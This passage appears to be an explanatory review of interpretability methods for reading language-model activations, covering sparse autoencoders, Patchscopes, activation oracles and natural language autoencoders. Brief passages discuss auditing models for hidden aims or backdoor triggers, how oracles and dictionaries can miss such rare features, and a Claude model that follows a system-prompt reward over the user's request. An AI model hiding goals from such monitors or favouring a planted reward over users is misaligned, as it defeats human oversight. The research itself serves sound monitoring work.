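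Most of the detailed results come from Claude models, whose parameters aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments exactly. They can use the method on open models, because Anthropic has released the code for it and worked with the website Neuronpedia on a demonstration. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model for the invited commentary. Murphy and Brostow's steering experiments also suggest that lens vectors affect what other models write.

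## Can sparse autoencoders split a vector into its concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of directions from millions of activation vectors, whereas a vocabulary lens can only return words already in its vocabulary. The SAE then rebuilds each vector from a few of these directions. Many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or legal citations. But the directions it learns depend on the dictionary's size, the training method and even the random starting values, so it is safer to treat the dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the vectors than as the model's own list of concepts.

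### Rebuilding a vector from a few directions

An SAE is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a strength, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions in proportion to those strengths. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formulas:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, z the list of strengths and x̂ the rebuilt vector. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, and the two b's are learned constants. Researchers call the entries features, although an entry may not match any single property of the text. A dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the vector has coordinates.

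Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features. Without the penalty, the network could copy the vector by using many entries at once. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose x is (3, 2, 0.3) and the dictionary has four directions. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and subtracts 0.5.

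| Entry | Direction | Dot product with x | Strength with ReLU | Strength with TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Banking | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Poetry | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0 |

With ReLU, the decoder rebuilds x as (2.5, 2.06, 0.75), with a squared error of 0.46. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.49. "Law" is active only because its direction overlaps with the one for "banking". The subtraction makes the other two strengths too low.

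TopK, a common variant, avoids both problems here. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the rebuilt vector is (3, 2, 0) and the squared error is only 0.09. Since k already limits the number of active features, the loss needs no penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this version on a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity. JumpReLU, another variant, learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets lower ones to zero. With a threshold of 1.5, it would give the same result as TopK in this example, but the number of active features can differ between vectors. BatchTopK also lets this number vary, because it keeps the largest values across a whole batch of vectors.

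Korznikov and colleagues trained a dictionary of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using vectors from 500 million tokens. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. They trained versions with 80 to 320 features active per vector.

### How the features get their labels

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so language models usually do it. One model reads the passages in which a feature was most active and writes a short description. A model then receives only this description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called fuzzing, in which the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

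A wrong label for a feature can get a high score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test passages will probably mention neither, in which case the label "mentions of Socrates" scores perfectly because it correctly predicts that the feature is never active.

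Zhang and Wang propose a harder test, in which a language model uses only the label to rank three passages where the feature has low, medium and high activation. For 80 artificial features, they compared a correct label with one that swapped high and medium activation. The correct label scored higher on their test for all 80 features. On tests that check only whether the feature is active, it scored higher for at most 22.

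Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, works through a real example from a small model with one layer. The token is "growing" in "Whenever I find myself growing grim", from *Moby Dick*. Only four features contributed noticeably:

| Label written by a person | Activation, as % of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | 45.4 |
| Words predicting me/myself/I? | 15.0 |
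| Word endings with "-ing" | 12.4 |
| Physical/human-body-related verbs | 8.3 |

The last feature's automatic label, about physical actions involving force or effort, doesn't fit "growing grim". Grindrod checked the passages that activated the feature most, such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and found that it responds to verbs that describe what body parts do. With the corrected label, all four features describe the token's role in the sentence. But Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. Most tokens activate more features, including some that are hard to connect with the text.

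### From 4,096 features to 34 million

The dictionary in the *Moby Dick* example dates from 2023 and has 4,096 features. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model talked about the bridge constantly and identified itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature's direction could influence the output, but Grindrod notes that such steering usually needs values far above the normal range and often makes a model produce nonsense.

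Other researchers trained SAEs for GPT-4 and for open models. Grindrod randomly sampled labels from a Gemma 2 dictionary. The first-layer labels included references to salt, roofing materials and air conditioning. One label at layer 12 was for family relationships and the emotions tied to them, and one at layer 25 was for mystical experiences and their effect on personal transformation.

The method also works on sentence embeddings, where a feature describes a whole sentence instead of one token. These features can represent a topic (railways), a language (French), a grammatical form (a question) or wording (a sentence that begins with "Despite"). They can help explain why a search program rates two texts as similar. With a decoder that turns embeddings back into text, researchers can also add a feature's direction to an embedding and read the result. This often changes more of the sentence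 than intended, because the directions of related features overlap.

### What the rebuilt vector leaves out

In the worked example, TopK left out the 0.3 in the third coordinate. Real SAEs also leave out part of their input. The trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B left about 15% of the variance unexplained.

The missing part seems to matter little for predicting the next token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) put rebuilt vectors into GPT-2 Small and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 0% means replacing the vectors with zeros and 100% means leaving them unchanged, three standard kinds of SAE scored 99.6% or 99.7%. But replacing vectors with zeros does so much damage that this scale makes smaller losses hard to see. For example, if zeros raised a model's loss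 from 3 to 13, a score of 99% would mean that the loss had risen to 3.1.

A small remainder also doesn't prove that the SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial vectors whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 active features out of 3,200. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

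When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 true directions. BatchTopK found 3, while TopK found 99.9% of them. In a second test, some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, with frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

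This test was demanding because the artificial vectors had only about 100 coordinates, roughly the number needed to recover 20 active features out of 3,200 by the compressed-sensing formula. Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304, so real vectors may be easier to split. Still, the task was possible, since TopK succeeded when the features were equally common. The variance explained did not show that the other three had failed.

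### Splitting one concept into many features

An SAE often divides one concept among many features, as with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Mistral 7B, the months of the year lie on a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE features that responded to month names in that model, and the 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the activation. An analyst would therefore have to look at dozens of features to see how the model represents months.

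Some splitting is unavoidable if too few features can be active at once. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1, using one feature at a time. Each direction can rebuild the points up to 5.7 degrees away on either side, so the whole circle takes 32 directions. For an error of 0.01, it takes 315. But if two features can be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that when the number of features allowed at once is smaller than the number of dimensions a concept needs, the required number of directions grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

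The penalty on total strength also encourages splitting when it isn't necessary. In a plane, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to rebuild any point with positive coordinates. Rebuilding (1, 1) from them takes a total strength of 2. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can rebuild the same point from that direction alone, with a strength of 1.41 and so a lower penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding such redundant directions always reduces the lowest achievable loss for an evenly spread feature, as long as λ isn't too large. Their proof doesn't cover TopK.

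### A women's-names feature that misses Lily

The sparsity penalty can also make a general feature stop working for particular cases, which researchers call absorption. Let (1, 0) stand for "woman's name" and (0, 1) for what is distinctive about "Lily". The vector for "Lily" is then (1, 1), and representing it with one diagonal "Lily" feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate features. The general feature therefore stays inactive for this name and in effect becomes "women's names other than Lily". Someone who used it to find women's names would miss every Lily, and its label would not include this exception.

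A standard test for absorption uses the first letters of words. An SAE's feature for words that begin with L may be inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature already includes the information about the first letter. In GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi found complete absorption in 21.4% of cases with BatchTopK, the best of the three standard SAEs they tested.

The paper's own method, SASA, learns groups of directions instead of single ones. In GPT-2, each group has six directions, and SASA keeps the 20 groups that respond most strongly to each vector. A group counts once toward that limit however many of its directions are used, so there is less reason to divide a circle among many features.

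| Test on GPT-2 Small | Standard SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 21.4% at best | 8.7% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 68.9% at best | 86.2% |
| Next-token prediction with rebuilt vectors | 99.6–99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score of automatic labels | 86.3–88.4% | 83.2% |

In the test with weekdays and other families, a classifier could use either one SASA group or up to six ordinary features, so SASA did not give it more numbers to work with. The groups also affect what the model writes. In prompts that Mistral 7B would usually continue with a month, removing the month group's part of the vector lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the weekday group's part instead lowered it only to 84.7%.

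However, a group can cover more than one concept. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of the group's six-dimensional space. An analyst would have fewer units to look at, but would have to study the layout of each one.

Matryoshka SAEs try to reduce absorption in another way, by nesting dictionaries inside each other. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the vector on its own, which tends to keep its features general. Across ten families of concepts, such as colours and countries, Matryoshka SAEs averaged 46.4% absorption, compared with 52.7% for TopK and 23.9% for SASA. The TopK result varied so much between training runs that it is uncertain whether Matryoshka SAEs do better than TopK.

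### Training the same dictionary twice

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, training it again should give much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values.

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up. They used an algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

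For Pythia 160M, a small model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Unshared features can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, features that appeared in more dictionaries had better labels.

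The model may have far more features than any dictionary can hold, so that each training run finds a different selection. This would explain why features found in only one run can have good labels. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, whereas on this explanation one might expect them to overlap more, since each would hold a larger part of the full set. Larger dictionaries may also reach rarer features, though, which are harder to find consistently. Longer training increased the overlap.

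How much dictionaries differ between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. TopK dictionaries differed more than those trained with ReLU and a penalty, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. But TopK was also the most accurate in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. A method that gives the same dictionary from every seed could still be repeating the same mistakes.

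### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Good labels would be stronger evidence if they appeared only for models that had learned something. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew. In a control where every token got a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

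One possible explanation is that an SAE can learn a "salt" feature from a random network because the network gives the word "salt" a similar vector whenever it appears. The label "mentions of salt" will be correct, but the feature reflects a regularity in the text that the network merely preserves.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In random models, most features responded to one token or a few, at every layer. In trained models, features responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. So the SAEs may well have found something the trained models had learned, but the label scores didn't show it.

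Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, in which the model was trained but part of the SAE was random. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder at random values. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares fully trained SAEs with these restricted ones.

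| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers conclude that standard scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The scores do seem too easy to achieve, but the third version is less random than it sounds. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a real feature. Training could therefore move these directions much closer to real features. In the versions with a fixed encoder or decoder, training could still adjust the other half.

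### Is there a correct dictionary to find?

Different dictionaries can describe the same vectors equally well. Grindrod illustrates this with texts about coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have the five features "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", and a text about a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have six features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one would be active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but someone reading its labels might not notice that the model represents colour and shape separately.

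In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in real dictionaries. As Grindrod reports, they found that larger dictionaries have features that smaller ones lack and that would improve the smaller ones' reconstructions. They also found that features from larger dictionaries can be split into features from smaller ones. Making a dictionary larger adds missing features but also merges some that were separate. If so, no size gives the basic units. Grindrod treats this conclusion as preliminary because it rests on only two SAEs.

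The data can also contain too little information to separate two concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds vectors can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every French text in the training data were about banks, and every text about banks were in French, "French" and "banking" would look like a single feature.

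### Strong features with weaker labels

An average over all the features in a dictionary can hide problems with the few that are most active. Zhang and Wang tested over 600 SAEs and sampled more than 28,000 features. They ranked the features in each SAE by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature supplies. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of features supplied 7.8% of the activation.

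Zhang and Wang then scored the labels with their ranking test, in which a random guess is right one time in six. The labels of the most dominant quarter of features were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. They call this hidden polysemanticity, because these features seem to have one meaning under standard tests but are harder to describe with a single label.

The average difference is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was larger for TopK and BatchTopK, at 5 to 6 percentage points, and absent for JumpReLU. Dominance measures only how active a feature is in the SAE, although Zhang and Wang describe the dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. A very active feature can have little effect on what the model writes.

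Dominant features were also more likely to be near-duplicates of other features. The most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many close matches per feature as the average, counting pairs of decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In one SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to "whose" and the possessive "'s". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's vectors in 18 prompts raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount, 0.56 and 0.61 on average. So two features can have different labels and nearly the same effect on the model.

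### Does a feature mean anything on its own?

Labelling features one at a time assumes that each has a meaning of its own. The meaning of a vector would then be the sum of its features' meanings. The meaning of "king", for instance, might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and argues against it.

Adding up the features reproduces the vector, but that doesn't prove that the features are units of meaning. Grindrod illustrates this with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be identical, so one could rebuild many words from a shared stock of strips, but a strip showing part of a letter has no meaning.

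Unlike with strips of paper, people can often say what activates a feature, and Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of the view. But many features, such as the Gemma features for sports injuries and aviation regulations, are too specific to be building blocks of other meanings. In the *Moby Dick* example, the "grow" feature supplies nearly all of the meaning of "growing", and the other three add details about its grammar and use. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem for definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else already seems to mean "red", so "coloured" adds nothing.

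Grindrod prefers holism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. On this view, features are no more basic than words, and both belong to the same network, in which similar meanings lie close together. But a network needs separate points, and between any two directions there is always another. Grindrod answers that most of these directions have no meaning. We wouldn't expect to find a concept halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning", for example.

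Absorption gives a practical reason not to interpret features in isolation, whichever view of meaning is right. Whether the "women's names" feature is active for "Lily" depends on whether the dictionary also has a "Lily" feature.

### Known questions and unknown ones

SAEs could still be useful despite these flaws, so researchers have compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks. The results in 2025 were mostly disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes on the original vectors. It found no consistent advantage for SAEs, even in situations where they seemed likely to help, such as when examples were few or labels were unreliable. SAEs also did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that tests both detecting concepts and steering models. For steering,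 asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than using SAEs. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported negative results, and their team made SAE research a lower priority that year.

A probe on the original vector has an advantage in such comparisons because it is trained on labelled examples of the exact property being tested and can use every part of the vector. An SAE learns its features without those labels and discards part of the vector. If the SAE has split the property among many features or absorbed it into others, a probe that uses only a few SAE features will miss some cases.

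*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng and colleagues (2025) whose title gives their answer, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples or concept chosen in advance, so it can find a property that nobody thought to look for. The same researchers have also used SAEs to generate hypotheses.

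*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses SAEs in this way to find where language models differ in performance. It joins the vector for each word in context to the probabilities that the models gave that word, and trains an SAE on the combined vectors. A feature can then pick out a specific kind of text that one model predicts better than another.

Many of the failures matter less for this purpose. If an SAE suggests that a model treats citations of Supreme Court cases in a special way, a researcher can collect new examples and test the idea with a probe or by steering, even though another random seed might have missed the feature. But searching a dictionary for a concept and not finding it is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because rare features are the ones SAEs most often miss. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who may be looking for a hidden aim that rarely affects what a model does.

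The reader also has to do much of the interpretation. A vector from Gemma-2-2B may activate over a hundred features, each with a label that could be wrong, and a list of them doesn't show how they relate to one another.

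## How can a language model put a vector into words?

A language model can describe an activation vector if researchers insert the vector into its input in place of a word. Early methods did this without training. Later ones train the model to answer questions about a vector, or to write a description from which another model can reconstruct the vector. Sentences can express how concepts relate to each other, which a list of tokens or features can't. But the model that writes them can add information that isn't in the vector.

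### Moving a vector into another prompt

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model twice. They first run it on the text they want to study and save an activation vector. They then run it on a different prompt, which lists a few well-known subjects with a short description of each and ends with the placeholder "x". In this second run, they replace the vector at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue the list. The second run has no access to the original text, so anything in the output that is specific to that text must come from the vector.

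They did this with the vectors at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model:

| Layer of the vector | What the model wrote, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles, famous for her beauty and humanitarian work |

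At first the vector mainly encodes "Wales", and attention then adds information from the earlier words. But the humanitarian work mentioned in the last row may not be in the vector at all, because once the vector identifies Diana, the remaining layers can supply her biography from what the model learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what the model can derive from a vector, which may be more than the vector stores.

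The same problem affects their comparison with probes. In one task, they inserted the vector for a company's name into a prompt about its chief executive and checked whether the right name appeared in the next 20 tokens. This worked 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a probe. Across 12 such tasks, the method did significantly better than probes on six and significantly worse on one. However, half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe. The researchers also inserted each vector at every layer in turn and counted a correct output at any layer as a success.

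*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a more conversational prompt. It puts the vector where the user's message would be and starts the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The model often keeps writing after it has covered what the vector contains. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may encode only "Mount Everest", and the rest may be an ordinary continuation of those words.

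To separate the two, Chen and colleagues compute a score for each token of the description:

score = P(token, with the vector) − P(token, without the vector)

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier words of the description. Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.7 with the vector and 0.1 without it, while "attraction" has 0.90 and 0.88. The scores are the differences, 0.6 and 0.02, so only "Everest" clearly depends on the vector. A low score doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information, because the vector may encode something that the earlier words also make likely.

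In a test on text-based games, the model used only a vector to choose which of two states an object was in, such as open or closed. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. A probe trained on 100 examples did about as well as the model.

### Training a model to answer questions about vectors

Ordinary training never gives a model middle-layer vectors as input, so models without special training unsurprisingly interpret them unreliably. Training a model to do this takes examples that pair vectors with correct descriptions, but nobody knows the full correct description of any vector. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) avoid this problem in *LatentQA* by asking about a property they put into the prompt themselves.

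For example, Pan and colleagues might instruct a model to talk like a pirate and then ask it about the weather. GPT writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." The researchers then insert vectors from the weather question into a copy of the model and train the copy to give the right answers. The copy doesn't see the instruction, so it has to find signs of it in the vectors.

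Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's vectors. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the vectors came from, a placeholder token for each vector, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

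h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula first scales v to the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), the scaled v is (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). Vectors of very different lengths therefore have a similar effect on the oracle.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues
- yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
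- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the vectors in the original text

The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and the equivalent of 90 hours on one of the newer H200s for Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle can find information that isn't in the text. They trained models on invented biographies, one of which might say that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. They ran these models on "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The text doesn't mention food, and the oracle had trained only on vectors from the original model and had never seen the biographies, so it couldn't get the answer from the text or from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with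 about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%.

When asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. The oracles therefore recovered only a small part of what these models had learned, although the vectors at the name may not have contained all of it. In another test, models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

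Oracles also give an answer even with little to base it on, because nothing in their training rewards them for expressing uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes two partial remedies, improving the training conversations and giving oracles vectors from several layers at once.

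### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no questions with known answers. They judge a description by how well another model can rebuild the vector from it. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. An NLA starts from three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model reads a text. The researchers save its vector h at one position, usually from a layer in the second half of the network, and scale it to length 1.
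2. The verbaliser receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with h (multiplied by a constant) in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only z. This copy stops at the layer that h came from, and a learned linear map turns its last vector there into a guess, ĥ.

The target model's parameters stay fixed. Training the other two minimises the average reconstruction loss:

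loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. Its output is a list of numbers, so the gradient of the loss shows how to change each parameter to bring ĥ closer to h.

This doesn't work as directly for the verbaliser, because its output is words. We can change "rabbit" to "hare", but we can't change it by 0.01 and measure the effect on the loss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones with a smaller error more likely. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser writes these three:

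| Description | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Reward relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a rabbit | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | +0.35 |
| A poem | (0, 1) | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| A recipe for rabbit | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.37 |

In this example, the reward is minus the error, and the average reward is −0.43. (The actual reward uses the logarithm of the error.) Training raises the probability of the first description and lowers that of the last. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to turn all three descriptions into vectors closer to h.

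The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The error could be just as small if both models used "purple" to mean a rabbit poem. A further penalty limits how far the verbaliser's word probabilities can move from a reference model's, and the way training starts also matters.

### Starting from summaries

If training starts from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer vector as a token embedding. The reconstructor then has nothing useful to learn from. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even while the reconstruction improved.

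Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history is cut off mid-word at "the Annals of the Jos". Its summary includes the need to complete "Joseon Dynasty" and the fact that the text is a formal historical narrative. They then train the verbaliser to write each summary from the target model's vector at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from the summary.

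The summaries are guesses about how another model would interpret the text, because Opus 4.5 is given only the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of short paragraphs under topic headings persists through the rest of training. The focus on the text and its likely continuation probably persists too, so a vector could contain other kinds of information that the verbaliser never learned to describe.

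### What the missing variance may contain

After the warm start alone, the rebuilt vectors explain about 30% to 40% of the variance among the original vectors. By the end of reinforcement learning, they explain 60% to 80%. Explained variance is only a rough guide to how much information the descriptions contain. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information.

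The missing part may include exact detail that a few hundred words leave out, and information that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might not be able to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even if other methods can detect it. The reconstructor may also fail to use some of the information in the description. The score ignores the vector's original length, because every vector is scaled to length 1 before the comparison.

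Chalnev independently developed a closely related method and reports early results in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The method also uses a warm start and reinforcement learning, on vectors from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, with descriptions of up to 128 tokens. The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. This is a worse result than a variance explained of 0.8, because for two vectors of length 1 the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the variance explained is at most 0.6.

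Chalnev then had GPT-5 answer yes/no questions from the descriptions and compared its answers with those of probes on the original vectors:

| Property | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Positive or negative opinion | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Language, after training on several languages | 99.5% | 78.5% |

The original descriptions were useless for identifying the language, probably because the verbaliser was trained only on English. They also contained the first digit of a two-digit arithmetic answer only 52% of the time, although a probe could recover it from the vector every time.

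Even so, in 95.7% of cases the rebuilt vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 999 candidates. A description can therefore identify a vector while omitting or changing much of what it encodes. In one story, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description of the vector at "She" has Sarah giving away marbles. The description keeps the idea of a woman giving away countable objects but changes her name and the objects.

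### From a rabbit to a mouse

One of Anthropic's examples is a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at the vector at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In paraphrase, the description is:

> This is a playful verse with a punchline, like a children's poem. It is probably about a rabbit that takes a carrot and eats it. The next line will probably end with "rabbit" or "habit".

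This suggests that the model has already selected the rhyme. The full description also contains invented details, which researchers call confabulations. For example, it quotes a line about "Wearing my white jacket" that isn't in the prompt. And "rabbit" is easy to guess from the carrot and "grab it", so the verbaliser could have worked out the rhyme itself.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers subtracted the original version's vector from the edited one's, which cancels out errors the two vectors share. They then added a multiple of the difference to the target model's vector at the line break and let the model continue the text.

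When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

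The result shows that editing the words can produce a direction with a predictable effect on the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because a direction built from a text full of "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely in any context.

Another experiment largely avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt offers a reward for even numbers, and the model almost always gives an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction had less effect. The edit doesn't name the number to output, so it seems to have changed how the model treated the reward. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's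 public interface.

### Asking a question or reading a description

An open-ended description can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. To learn this from an activation oracle, someone would have had to suspect that the model took the user for a Russian speaker and ask about it.

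But the verbaliser's description may leave out the property an auditor cares about, whereas an oracle's answer has to address the auditor's question. An oracle can also use vectors from a whole passage at once, while an NLA describes one vector at a time.

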